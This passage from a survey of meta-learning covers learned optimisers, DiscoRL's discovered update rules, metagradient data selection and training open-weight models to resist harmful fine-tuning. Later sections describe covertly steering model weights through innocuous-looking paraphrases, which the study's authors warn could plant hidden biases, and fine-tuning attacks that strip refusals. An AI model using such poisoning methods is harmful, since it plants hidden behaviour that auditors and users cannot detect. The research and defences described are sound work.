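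$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{meta}} = (1-a)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}} + a\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$$

where a rises from 0 to 1 during meta-training. The imitation loss measures separately how far the learned step differs from the expert's in direction and in length. By the end only the task counts, so the learned optimiser can improve on its teacher.

| Optimiser | Meta-training | What the user sets | Largest language model | Result on that model |
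|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeLO | about 4,000 TPU-months | planned number of steps | 8 billion | unstable, worse than an untuned rival |
| Celo2 | 4.5 GPU-hours | step size, weight decay | 1.3 billion | better than AdamW, close to Muon |
| Celo2 trained with ELO | under 7 GPU-hours | step size, weight decay | 1.3 billion | better than AdamW, worse than Muon |

AdamW is the common variant of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step (weight decay). On smaller language models, with 30 and 124 million parameters, the ELO version beat Muon too.

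The optimisers that reached the largest scale used far less meta-training than VeLO and left fewer decisions to the network. VeLO learned a schedule from runs of a certain length, and that schedule was wrong for longer runs. Celo2 avoids this problem because it does not learn a schedule.

Huang and colleagues also found that models trained with the learned optimisers overfitted on ImageNet under the settings that suited AdamW. These models needed much stronger data augmentation (random changes to the training pictures), which made AdamW's results worse. An update rule therefore affects how well the trained model generalises as well as how quickly it learns. None of these outer loops scored generalisation to new data, so nobody had selected for this difference in generalisation.

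### How a prediction gets its meaning

In reinforcement learning, an update rule has more to do than choose the size and direction of steps. An agent receives a reward now and then, and the rule has to determine which earlier actions deserve credit for it. Most hand-designed rules use a value function v, which predicts future reward. After each action, the rule computes a target from the reward r and the prediction for the next situation, then moves the current prediction towards it:

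$$v(s_t)\;\rightarrow\; r_{t+1}+\gamma\,v(s_{t+1})$$

γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. Suppose that γ is 0.9 and a game gives a single reward of 1 on its last move. The prediction just before that move settles at 1, the one before it at 0.9 and the one before that at 0.81, so news of the reward travels backwards through the game. Using one prediction to improve another in this way is called bootstrapping.

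The output v forecasts reward only because of the formula for its target. If the target were 1 when the game ends on the next move and 0 otherwise, the same output would learn to estimate the chance that the game is about to end. A network that computes the targets can therefore lead to kinds of prediction that no designer has thought of.

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel et al., 2020) used this idea in a rule called Learned Policy Gradient (LPG). Mostly in small grid worlds, the outer loop learned both what the agents should predict and how to use the predictions. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Kemaev et al., 2025), published in *Nature*, presented its successor, Google DeepMind's DiscoRL.

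### Inside DiscoRL

A DiscoRL agent has a policy π, which gives a probability to each possible action. It also puts out two lists of numbers to which the designers assigned no meaning. One, y, depends on the agent's situation, and the other, z, depends on the situation and on a possible action. (The agent also makes some conventional predictions, including an action value.)

A second network, the meta-network, serves as the update rule. It takes in a stretch of the agent's experience: its policy and predictions at each step, its actions, the rewards and any endings of episodes. From these it computes targets π̂, ŷ and ẑ, and the agent's weights change so as to reduce

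$$\mathcal{L}(\theta;\omega)=D(\hat\pi,\pi_\theta)+D(\hat y,y_\theta)+D(\hat z,z_\theta)$$

plus a term for the conventional predictions. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also appeared in the derivation for log loss. The meta-network receives neither the pictures on the screen nor the agent's weights, so the same rule can train agents of different sizes in environments that look nothing alike.

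The meta-network starts with random weights, and its first targets are meaningless. The outer loop improves them by asking how a change in the rule would have changed the reward that the agent earned after learning. For a single update of size α, from θ to θ′, the metagradient is

$$\nabla_\omega J(\theta') = -\alpha\,\frac{\partial^2\mathcal{L}}{\partial\omega\,\partial\theta}\,\nabla_{\theta'}J(\theta')$$

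J is the agent's expected reward. The gradient on the right gives the changes in the agent's weights that would have earned more reward, and the second derivative translates them into changes in the rule. Suppose the targets happen to make some part of y rise shortly before large rewards, and the policy's target happens to depend on that part. If agents trained this way earn more reward, the metagradient strengthens both connections, and that part of y comes to mean that a large reward is near, although nobody chose that meaning.

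Hundreds of agents learn in parallel, each in its own environment, and all use the same meta-network. The program averages their metagradients. Each metagradient covers a window of about 20 updates, because longer windows take too much memory even with the methods the team developed for computing metagradients at scale.

### Results on familiar and unfamiliar games

Oh and colleagues discovered one rule, Disco57, on the 57 games of the standard Atari benchmark. New agents trained with the finished rule achieved an interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the scores) of 13.86, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1. This was higher than the score of any earlier rule, including MuZero, DeepMind's planning algorithm.

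These new agents played the same games used to discover the rule, so other benchmarks are a better test of it. On ProcGen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels, Disco57 beat MuZero and PPO, a widely used hand-designed rule that limits how far the policy can move in one update. In NetHack, a long and complicated dungeon game, Disco57 would have placed third in a 2021 competition with more than 40 teams, without the game-specific knowledge that other leading entries used.

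Oh and colleagues added ProcGen and DMLab-30, a set of three-dimensional tasks, to the environments used to discover Disco103. It did about as well as Disco57 on Atari and better elsewhere, including on benchmarks that weren't used to discover either rule. Disco103 reached human level in Crafter, a survival game, and came close to MuZero in Sokoban, a puzzle that requires planning ahead. A rule discovered only in simple grid worlds did much worse on Atari.

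Variety may not account for the whole improvement, because Disco103 also used more compute. Disco57 took 64 hours on 1,024 TPU cores, and Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048. Both used much less compute than VeLO. The best version of Disco57 appeared after about 600 million steps per game, roughly as much experience as three ordinary experiments on all 57 games.

After the discovery, Oh and colleagues examined what y and z had come to mean. The predictions often changed sharply just before important events. A separate network forecast large rewards and the future randomness of the agent's policy better from these predictions than from the policy or the value function. When the researchers altered a prediction about a later situation, the targets for earlier situations changed, so the rule had learned a form of bootstrapping. Performance dropped sharply when they prevented this bootstrapping.

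This is good evidence about how the rule works on games. It isn't enough to predict how the rule would behave in a new kind of environment, so that still has to be tested.

### DiscoRL with partners that also learn

Every environment in DiscoRL's training had fixed rules. If an agent has a partner that is also learning, the partner's behaviour changes along with the agent's, so the same action may have different results a little later. Luo and Li (2026) tested Disco103 under these conditions in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, comparing it mainly with MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO.

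In the first three simple tasks, with eight runs each, Disco103 earned less than MAPPO in all 24 runs. The results were more mixed when the two agents had to move to separate goals. Disco103 was well behind after about 131,000 steps. After a million steps, its team earned slightly more reward than MAPPO's (1.83 against 1.74), although the difference was only borderline by one of the two statistical tests. However, both agents ended on their goals in 68% of Disco103's episodes, compared with 95% of MAPPO's. The reward depended partly on distance to the goals, so a team could score well by getting close.

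Team scores can also hide what an individual agent has learned. After the short training, the Disco103 team's return rose by 1.07. But when Luo and Li paired the trained agent with its original, untrained partner, the return was 0.12 lower than before any training. So the improvement came from the partner and from habits that worked only between the two trained agents.

In the kitchen game Overcooked, training with either MAPPO or Disco103 made agents worse at working with unfamiliar partners. MAPPO's score with these partners fell by 9.8 points to 3.0, and Disco103's fell by 3.4 points to 10.0, so an untrained agent would have been a better partner than either. Luo and Li emphasise that Disco103's score with unfamiliar partners is more than three times as high as MAPPO's. With their own partners, MAPPO scored 18.5 and Disco103 scored 2.8. Some of the unfamiliar partners were scripts that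 could cook competently on their own, and an agent that keeps out of their way does little harm. Disco103 got in its partners' way about half as often as MAPPO did.

Luo and Li also looked at Disco103's predictions during these runs. The predictions that had carried information about coming events on Atari were spread almost evenly over all their possible values, and so carried hardly any. Luo and Li attribute this to the changing partner. Part of the reason might also be that their runs were very short compared with the hundreds of millions of steps in DiscoRL's own experiments. The predictions still had some use, because without them the policy settled too early on a few actions.

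They then tried to adapt the rule by continuing its meta-training with learning partners. In the task with separate goals, agents trained with the adapted rules gained less with unfamiliar partners than agents trained with the original Disco103. In Overcooked, the best adapted version gained 0.21 points on average and the original gained 0.38, with wide margins of error. One version gained 1.4 points with the competent scripts. A longer round of meta-training produced 48 more rules, whose weights differed considerably from the original's. Luo and Li have not yet reported how agents trained with these rules perform, so they have not shown that the adaptation improved the rule.

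### Rules that people can read

For VeLO and DiscoRL, researchers chose the score, the training problems and the form of the rule. Meta-training determined how the rule responds to a particular piece of evidence, so researchers had to study that afterwards. A short formula or program that worked as well would be easier to study.

One way to get such a rule is to train a network and then rewrite it as a formula. In *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, Lu and colleagues (2022) used a network to learn only the part of a PPO-like algorithm that penalises large changes in the policy. They then analysed the trained network and wrote a formula that does much the same. They had also constrained the network before training, based on theory that gives guarantees for any algorithm of this type whose penalty is never negative and is zero, with zero slope, when the policy doesn't change. The network's inputs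 are all zero when the policy doesn't change, and it has no constant terms, so its output is zero then too. A final operation removes negative values.

Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, compared the main ways to obtain a rule. They trained networks with evolution strategies or metagradients, trained other networks to copy them, searched for formulas that imitate them, and asked a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, to propose rules as code. The language model started from a known algorithm and received the results of its earlier proposals.

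For the penalty in PPO, the language model's rules did worst in the training environments and best in new ones. These rules closely resembled PPO, which already works in many settings. For a simple optimiser with eight inputs, the language model did best in both training and new environments. For OPEN, an optimiser with 20 inputs that include signs of inactive units and the stage of training, both the language model's proposals and the search for formulas failed badly. In a version of OPEN with memory, the language model's best rule was nearly identical to Adam, yet it did better than the learned network in new environments. The language model could not propose rules for LPG because it had no known algorithm to start from.

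Goldie and colleagues recommend language models when the inputs are few and easy to understand, and networks when there are many. They ran each method only once per setting, and the language model's rules had the advantage of learning rates tuned for each environment. The language model, o3-mini, dates from early 2025, and newer models may not share its trouble with 20 inputs. The more lasting result is that its readable rules generalised well largely because they stayed close to already widely tested algorithms.

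Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, tried to find update rules less like known algorithms. They had GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus write complete update rules as code, and prohibited standard mechanisms such as value functions with bootstrapping. A program kept the best rules, and the language models rewrote parts of them or combined two into one. They tested each rule by training agents from scratch 25 times, five times in each of five environments. A search of ten generations took about 300 hours on four GPUs.

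The two best rules both came from GPT-5.2. One, CG-FPD, learns a model of the environment, uses it to plan a few steps ahead and trains the policy to imitate the plans. The other, DF-CWP-CP, adjusts the policy directly by differentiating through such a model. The table gives the scores in some of the ten test environments, where higher is better:

| Environment | Used in the search | Best hand-designed rule | CG-FPD | DF-CWP-CP |
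|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | yes | −128 | −106 | −109 |
| Acrobot | yes | −62 | −91 | −79 |
| HalfCheetah | yes | 4,989 | 2,408 | 2,104 |
| Swimmer | no | 95 | 248 | 220 |
| Walker2d | no | 4,595 | 1,604 | 1,298 |

The evolved rules are competitive on some tasks and far behind on others, even after an extra stage in which a language model suggested ranges for their internal settings. Sygkounas and colleagues acknowledge that both rules recombine known mechanisms.

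These rules are also unstable, even though their code is readable. Agents trained with them often reach a high score and then lose it before training ends. The search scored each rule by the best result at any point in a run, so it gave no advantage to rules that let agents keep their high scores. VeLO's losses rise in the middle of a run for the same kind of reason.

Readable code made the problem easier to investigate. Sygkounas and colleagues could see that CG-FPD plans only a few steps ahead and makes no estimate of the reward beyond them, so they added one. Results varied less between runs, but the best scores fell, from 241 to 195 in a spacecraft-landing task. Someone who cared more about consistency could keep the change. They could also prohibit a mechanism by name and check the code for it, although this would cover only the forms a reader would recognise. With DiscoRL, the nearest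 equivalent is to cut off the inputs that the meta-network would need for bootstrapping, as Oh and colleagues did to test whether the rule depended on bootstrapping.

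## Choosing training data and settings by their effect on the trained model

Every update rule, learned or hand-designed, depends on the data it works with, which developers mostly choose with hand-written filters and a few trial runs. They can also choose it using the metagradient, the derivative that Google DeepMind used to improve DiscoRL's update rule. The metagradient measures how a trained model's performance would change with a slight change to a choice made before or during training, such as how much each training example counts. A developer then has to specify only what the finished model should do well on, and the outer loop searches for data that lead to that result.

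### The metagradient for one step

Give each training example i a weight wᵢ, which is 1 in ordinary training, and let gᵢ be the gradient of its loss at the model's starting weights θ₀. One training step of size α gives

$$\theta_1=\theta_0-\alpha\sum_i w_i g_i$$

Raising wᵢ slightly moves θ₁ in the direction −αgᵢ. By the chain rule, the held-out loss L changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial L(\theta_1)}{\partial w_i}=-\alpha\,\nabla L(\theta_1)\cdot g_i$$

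The dot product multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. If it is positive, training on the example also lowers the held-out loss, so the example should get more weight.

Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, which both start at 0. The step size is 0.1 and the held-out loss is ½(a − 1)². The first training example has gradient (−2, 0) and the second has (1, −1). A step on both examples moves a and b to 0.1, where the held-out gradient is (−0.9, 0). The metagradient is −0.1 × 1.8 = −0.18 for the first example and −0.1 × (−0.9) = 0.09 for the second, so the first lowers the held-out loss and the second raises it. Leaving out the second example moves a to 0.2 and reduces the held-out loss from 0.405 to 0.320. This drop of 0.085 is close to the metagradient's estimate of 0.09.

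### Thousands of steps

In a full training run, each example also affects every later step. To compute its total effect, a program has to work backwards from the final loss through the whole run, which requires the model's state at every step. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* that the most direct method would take terabytes of storage even for a toy classifier of handwritten digits.

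Their algorithm, REPLAY, saves only a few states and recomputes the others. It splits the run into k segments and saves the state at the start of each. Then it goes through the segments in reverse, repeating the training inside each one to recover the states it needs, and splits a segment again if it is still too long. For T steps, it stores about k logₖT states and takes as much computation as 1 + logₖT training runs. With 1,024 steps and k = 32, it stores about 64 states instead of 1,024 and takes three runs instead of one. The repeated training has to reproduce the original states exactly, so the order of the data and all other random choices must stay fixed. Differentiating through a step also takes two to three times as many operations as the usual gradient computation. With REPLAY, Engstrom and colleagues could compute exact metagradients for models with up to two billion parameters.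 *GUILD* (2026) uses the same algorithm to measure how each recorded robot trajectory affects the trained controller.

Even an exact metagradient can be useless, because a trained model's loss can respond so erratically to small changes in the data that the slope at one point doesn't predict the loss a short distance away. When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to standard training routines, the metagradients were often infinite.

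They therefore look for training routines that respond smoothly. To test a routine, they train a model three times, shifting the data by the same small amount between runs, and check whether each weight moves in the same direction on both shifts. A score from −1 to 1 measures this agreement, giving more importance to weights that move further. For a small image classifier, wider layers, a different position for the normalisation layers and a scaled-down final output all raised the score. The smoothest routines were slightly less accurate than the best ones, but metagradients could change their results far more effectively.

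### One count per example

A dataset either contains an example or doesn't, so Engstrom and colleagues keep a whole-number count of copies of each example. After each training run, their program computes the metagradients, picks a random fraction of the examples, and adds or removes one copy of each according to the sign of its metagradient. They tested this on the smallest track of DataComp, a competition to select image–caption pairs for a fixed training procedure. Their method improved the average score over 38 benchmarks by about as much, relative to the previous best method, as that method had improved it relative to no filtering.

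They also selected fine-tuning data for Gemma-2B, a small Google language model, from a pool of 270,679 instruction examples. LESS, an earlier method in the table, picks examples whose gradients resemble those of the target task.

| Fine-tuning data | BBH (reasoning) | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|
| All examples | 35.2% | 41.2% |
| Selected by LESS | 35.2% | 41.8% |
| Selected by metagradients | 36.7% | 42.5% |

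The gains were modest, and signs of overfitting appeared as the selection went on. The program was adjusting 270,679 counts to lower the loss on only a handful of target questions.

Engstrom and colleagues started from a constant learning rate and used metagradients to adjust the schedule. After 50 rounds, the schedule matched the best of more than 1,000 from a conventional search. But the rounds have to run one after another, while a conventional search can run on many machines at once, and Engstrom and colleagues advise against using metagradients for so few settings. Someone could also use metagradients to degrade a model by finding training data that raise its held-out loss.

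### A network that rates text

A count for one example is no help with text that arrives later. Calian, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *DataRater*, instead trained a network with 50 million parameters to rate any piece of text. Within each training batch, the ratings rᵢ become weights that add up to 1:

$$w_i=\frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}}$$

An inner model takes two training steps with these weights. The program then measures the model's loss on a held-out batch and uses the metagradient through both steps to adjust the rater. Eight inner models, each with 400 million parameters, train in parallel and restart periodically, so the rater is trained on different stages of learning. Longer windows of up to eight steps gave very similar results, but even eight steps are too few to directly reward the rater for choosing data whose benefit appears only much later. Once the rater is trained,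 a developer uses it to score a large collection of text and discards the lowest-rated part.

Calian and colleagues trained one rater for each of three datasets: the Pile, C4, and a less filtered version of C4 called C4/noclean. The table gives results for language models with a billion parameters, before and after filtering. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most sensible continuation of a passage.

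| Dataset | Discarded | Loss on its own held-out text | Loss on Wikipedia | HellaSwag accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 75% | 2.08 → 2.03 | 2.35 → 2.24 | 41.5% → 46.2% |
| C4/noclean | 50% | 1.64 → 1.59 | 3.01 → 2.99 | 35.0% → 36.9% |
| C4 | 10% | 2.64 → 2.63 | 2.95 → 2.97 | 50.3% → 50.8% |

On the Pile and C4/noclean, models trained on filtered data needed considerably less compute to match models trained on unfiltered data. The largest saving was 46.6%, after subtracting the compute used to run the rater. C4 already had strict filters, so filtering it further helped little, and by some measures models trained on the further-filtered data never matched models trained on the original C4.

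These savings don't count the compute used to train the rater, which was 58.4% of the compute needed to train a single billion-parameter model. Even at the largest saving, a developer would therefore have to train two models of that size before the rater saved more compute than its own training used. Calian and colleagues expect developers to use each rater for many models, some of them much larger.

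The raters were trained with models of 400 million parameters, but they also worked for models of other sizes. Across three datasets, four sizes from 50 million to a billion parameters and seven measures, filtering improved 73 of 84 results. The best share of data to discard was the same at every size, so developers can find it with the smallest model.

Much of the low-rated text in the Pile would be poor training data for almost any model. It included broken character encodings, scanning errors, long stretches of blank space and tables of numbers. The rater also gave low ratings to private security keys and to text in languages other than English. More than 97% of the Pile is in English, so a model gains little on the held-out text by learning other languages.

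### Ratings that stop distinguishing good data from bad

Each of these raters filtered the dataset it had trained on. Du, Li and Yang (2026), in *Scalable, Transferable Meta-network for Data Selection Requires a Different Loss*, investigated why raters tend to do badly on new data. They studied a cheaper method that compares two models, one trained only on the training data and another that also trains on the held-out data. An example's value Δᵢ is the amount by which the second model's loss on it is lower. The usual objective is to make the weighted average of these values as large as possible:

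$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\Delta_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

An example gains weight only if its value is above the current average. As the best examples gain weight, the average rises and examples that were above it fall below it. With a separate weight for each example, nearly all the weight ends up on the best one, and the remaining weights no longer distinguish useful examples from harmful ones.

To test this, Du and colleagues mixed school maths problems with unsafe examples and measured how accurately a rater picked out the unsafe ones. Accuracy rose at first, then fell to about 60%. When they instead trained the rater to predict each Δᵢ separately, it reached 98.6% on its training data and 98.0% on new data. Their theorem doesn't strictly cover DataRater, because DataRater makes examples compete only within a batch, but they note that its results also depended on when its training stopped. *On the Difficulty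 of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection* (2026) analyses another problem, the low signal-to-noise ratio of the gradients that train a rater.

### Predicting a run from earlier runs

Metagradients require a training run to differentiate through. Another way to choose settings, which takes less compute, is to predict the outcome from records of earlier runs. *Meta Models* (Li and Liu, 2026) does this with TabPFN, the network for tables that was trained on random datasets. Given the settings and losses of past language-model runs as context, TabPFN predicts the loss of a run with new settings, with no change to its weights. It made 1,905 such predictions in 1.8 seconds.

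The predictions were accurate for models of familiar sizes, with average errors of 0.008 and 0.006 on two large collections of runs. For models larger than any in the context, the errors rose to 0.018 and 0.023, about the same as those of a language model that other researchers had fine-tuned for the task. Such fine-tuning takes many hours of computation.

Li and Liu reduced errors on larger models by adding the losses from the first 20% of training to TabPFN's context. In seven runs, this cut the average error on the rest of training by 56%, though the benefit varied from run to run. This figure measures how well TabPFN continues a run already under way, which is easier than predicting the outcome from the settings alone.

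A forecast of a run still in progress shows the same difference. In August 2026, Li and Liu used TabPFN to make a fixed prediction for Marin, a public model with about 535 billion parameters, after 3.8% of its training. Over the next 14 measurements, up to 14.6% of training, the prediction's average error was 0.022. The project's own scaling law (a formula fitted to smaller runs) had an average error of 0.058, but it hadn't used the early measurements from the large run. Without those measurements, TabPFN's error was 0.079, higher than the scaling law's.

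TabPFN can therefore help a developer choose among settings that resemble those in the records, but Li and Liu have not found a way to recognise when a prediction goes too far beyond those records. In the tests on larger models, TabPFN had records of every data mixture, so those tests don't show whether it could predict the effect of a new mixture.

### What the held-out set leaves out

All of these methods improve whatever the held-out loss measures. In the two-weight example, the held-out loss depends only on a. A third training example with the gradient (−2, 50) would have the same metagradient as the first, −0.18 at the same θ₁, although it changes b by 5 in a single step. If b affected how the model answers medical questions and the held-out set contained none, the outer loop would not penalize that example for changing those answers.

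DataRater's results on C4 show a mild case of this. The held-out text came from C4, and filtering lowered the loss on C4 for all four model sizes. On Wikipedia, the loss stayed the same for the two smaller sizes and rose slightly for the two larger ones.

A billion-parameter model trained on C4, which was cleaned with hand-written filters and no rater, scored 50.3% on HellaSwag. A model of the same size trained on C4/noclean after filtering by the rater scored 36.9%, and it was also worse on Wikipedia and on all four of the other accuracy tests. The hand-written filters may have removed more text. The rater also had a different objective, which was to help models learn C4/noclean itself, clutter included. It did lower the loss on that dataset, but its objective didn't reward making the text resemble C4.

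Calian and colleagues warn that a held-out set that underrepresents some groups of people could lead a rater to discard text about them. They also found that the rater strongly favoured forums, podcasts and question-and-answer sites when they used human-curated conversations as the held-out data.

Adding more kinds of data to the held-out set doesn't fully solve the problem, because the outer loop still has to trade them off. *SkillRater* (2026) reports that a single rater for images and text improves some abilities at the expense of others. It therefore trains separate raters for visual understanding, reading text in images, and science and maths, though someone still has to choose which abilities get one.

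Someone reading the selected data may not be able to tell what the outer loop was optimising. Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, trained a language model to paraphrase Wikipedia articles and rewarded each paraphrase according to its metagradient. In one experiment, the target was a QR code in the weights of a second model, GPT-2. After ordinary training on the paraphrases, the changes in a small patch of GPT-2's weights formed a code that a phone could scan. Thrush and colleagues ran this experiment only once, but they also embedded the number 67 in a smaller patch, using paraphrases that still read like normal ones.

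This degree of control depended on computing the metagradient for the optimiser used in training. In Thrush and colleagues' experiments, the reward for a single step of plain gradient descent, which is the dot product derived above, failed to produce the intended effects. The method worked when the derivative included the extra terms for Adam, whose steps also depend on running averages of the gradients. Thrush and colleagues warn that an attacker could use the method to give models hidden biases. Checking the training text would be a weak defence, so an auditor would also need to know the target and test the trained model for other effects.

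### Held-out sets for safety and privacy

A developer can also include safety in the held-out loss. Fine-tuning a language model on ordinary instructions can weaken its refusals of harmful requests, even if none of the examples looks harmful. *SEAL* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) chooses fine-tuning data so that the resulting model still fits a set of safe answers. It avoids computing the full metagradient by training two models side by side, one on the fine-tuning data alone and the other on the safe answers as well. If the second model has a higher loss on an example than the first, the example probably conflicts with the safe answers, and SEAL lowers its weight. Compared with random selection, this raised the fine-tuned models' win rates by 8.5% and 9.7% on two base models.

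Du and colleagues used only 100 harmful requests with refusals as their held-out set. They rated two public instruction datasets and fine-tuned models on the 1,000 lowest-rated examples, which should be the most harmful. These models complied with harmful requests 53.6% of the time on average, compared with 29.3% after training on random examples. When the rater had trained on one dataset and rated the other, the figure was still 48.5%. This is good evidence that a small held-out set can help locate harmful data, even in a new dataset. The experiment doesn't measure how safe a model would be after training on the remaining examples.

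Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, removed examples linked to unsafe behaviour and trained models on the rest. To rate about a million examples, they used a simplified form of gradient comparison, limited to the last four blocks of the network. After the removal, an automated attack called GCG succeeded up to 22% less often, and the models kept most or all of their abilities. The removed data included arithmetic word problems and failed attempts to use software tools, which a filter for harmful content would have little reason to remove.

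Exact metagradients can also improve privacy audits. Some training methods add noise to limit what a model can reveal about any one training example. An auditor can test this limit by adding a random subset of special examples, called canaries, to the training data and then trying to tell from the trained model which ones were included. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (Boglioni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used metagradients to design canaries that are easier to detect. In some settings, these more than doubled the leakage that an audit could prove. Canaries designed on a small network also worked on larger networks, so an auditor doesn't have to differentiate through the training of the model under test.

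The safety methods work only while the developer controls the fine-tuning data. Once the developer releases a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune the model on data that no rater has filtered.

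## Training a model to resist later harmful fine-tuning

When a model's weights are public, a few steps of fine-tuning on the wrong data are often enough to remove the refusals added by safety training. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, reviewed the usual protections and found a gap in each. A licence needs someone to enforce it, and a user can delete the few lines of code that filter a model's output. Restricted access did not stop Meta's Llama from leaking online. Henderson and colleagues proposed protecting the weights themselves, by training a model so that later harmful fine-tuning works poorly.

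### MAML with one sign reversed

MAML looks for starting weights from which a little training works well. Henderson and colleagues look for starting weights from which one kind of training works badly. Their objective is close to MAML with the sign of one term reversed:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}(\theta)\;-\;\lambda\,\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\theta_k)$$

- θ stands for the weights that the developer will release.
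- θₖ are the weights of a copy after k steps of harmful fine-tuning, which the program simulates in the inner loop.
- L_harm(θₖ) is that copy's loss on further examples of the harmful task. MAML would add this term to make it small, and the minus sign makes the outer loop raise it.
- L_keep(θ) is the loss of the released model on its proper work. Without this term, the outer loop could succeed by ruining the network.
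- λ sets how much resistance counts against ability. Henderson and colleagues in effect use 1.

A third term, with a plus sign, could reward the model for still learning harmless tasks well. Henderson and colleagues left this to future work, and the main later methods don't include one either.

Reversing the sign creates a difficulty that MAML doesn't have. Suppose the harmful task has the loss ½(θ − φ)² and the attacker's step size is 0.2, so that each step removes a fifth of the distance to the solution φ. The outer loop can raise the loss without limit by moving θ further away, but this gives little protection. A start ten times as far from φ has a hundred times the loss, yet eleven steps of fine-tuning bring it below the nearer start's initial loss. A defender would do better with a region where the harmful loss is high and nearly flat, because the small gradient there would make the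 attacker's steps small. Unlike this quadratic, a neural network's loss might have such a region.

### From biographies to hazardous knowledge

Henderson and colleagues tried this on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, with a collection of professional biographies. The model had to remain good at identifying a person's profession and become hard to fine-tune for identifying the person's gender. (They replaced all the pronouns with "they" and "their", since otherwise even an untrained network could learn the second task from ten examples.) They measured success by the attacker's advantage from having the pre-trained weights:

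$$\mathcal{E}_n=\max_f M\big(f(\theta,D_n)\big)-\max_f M\big(f(\theta_{\text{random}},D_n)\big)$$

Here f is a way of fine-tuning, Dₙ is a set of n examples and M is the resulting performance. If the difference is zero or less, the attacker might as well start from random weights.

The simulated attacker took 16 steps, while the real one could take up to 1,000 and try 50 combinations of settings. The protected model still did about as badly on the blocked task as a randomly initialised one, regardless of the amount of data. An older method that only removes information from the current weights, with no simulated fine-tuning, gave no protection, so the inner loop was essential. A two-way classifier that is always wrong has a very high loss, but its owner can recover every answer by swapping the labels. Henderson and colleagues added a correction to the simulated attacker to rule this out.

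Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied the idea to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their method, TAR, avoids second derivatives with MAML's shortcut of computing the gradient at the attacked weights and applying it to the original ones. When they reversed the attacker's loss, as Henderson and colleagues had, the loss rose sharply for the first few simulated steps but stayed low for later ones, much as the parabola would suggest. So for hazardous knowledge they changed the outer loop's target to high entropy, which means training the attacked model to spread its probability evenly over all possible next words. This eventually worked throughout the simulated attack.

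The tests covered biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. They used WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of expert knowledge related to hazardous knowledge. The simulated attacks lasted 64 steps, while the tests used up to 26 forms of fine-tuning, which lasted 500 steps by default. In the table, guessing would score 25%, and "general knowledge" means accuracy on MMLU, excluding the related subjects.

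| Subject | Original model | Best earlier method, after attacks | TAR, before attacks | TAR, after attacks | General knowledge, original → TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 61.3% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 44.3% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 41.3% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

The earlier methods lost most of their effect under attack and TAR lost little, but models trained with TAR scored 10.6 percentage points lower on general knowledge on average. The setting λ controls the balance between resistance to attack and general knowledge. In biosecurity, lowering λ from 4 to 1 brought general knowledge back up to 62.5% but weakened resistance, with accuracy on biosecurity questions after the attacks rising to 39.9%.

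TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning, the ordinary model complied with 72.5% of harmful requests and the TAR model with 63.9%. The TAR model's conversation score had also dropped from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

Benign fine-tuning still worked in the one field that Tamirisa and colleagues tested. Training the biosecurity model on economics raised its accuracy in that subject from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its WMDP score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. But they warn that an honest user whose data includes some of the blocked material may get a poor model. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) raises a similar objection to a meta-learned defence for image generators, which it says damages the model whether the adaptation is malicious or legitimate. That paper proposes a competing method, but the objection follows from the design, since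 the outer loop responds to data and has no information about a user's intentions.

### Cheaper and stronger simulations

Later work has mostly tried to reduce the loss of ability or to simulate stronger attackers. Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, also train an attacked copy and use its gradients to change the original. They change a weight only if the gradient for preserving ordinary abilities would move it in the same direction. In their biosecurity experiment, they allowed MMLU accuracy to fall by at most one point. They report a 40% improvement over a version of TAR adapted to their set-up, but their largest model had only a billion parameters.

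Sondej and colleagues also offer a hypothesis, which they did not test directly, for why simulated fine-tuning helps. Ordinary unlearning may leave the unwanted circuits in place but inactive, and gradients can't be used to locate and erase inactive circuits. Training the copy of the model on the harmful data would reactivate these circuits so that gradients could be used to locate them.

*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) introduces SEAM, which trains a model until its gradients for harmful and harmless data point in opposing directions, so that harmful fine-tuning damages everything else the model can do. SEAM uses the same comparison of gradients that helps in choosing training data, and doesn't simulate a whole attack. It lowered Llama-2-7B's average score on four tests of ability only slightly, from 51.6% to 50.8%. Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the model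 on categories of harm that SEAM had not used. Under their most intense attack, the ordinary model's harmfulness score was 77.5% and the SEAM-trained model's was 0. But the SEAM-trained model's average ability score had also fallen to 26.6%, so its harmfulness score reflects lost ability more than refusal.

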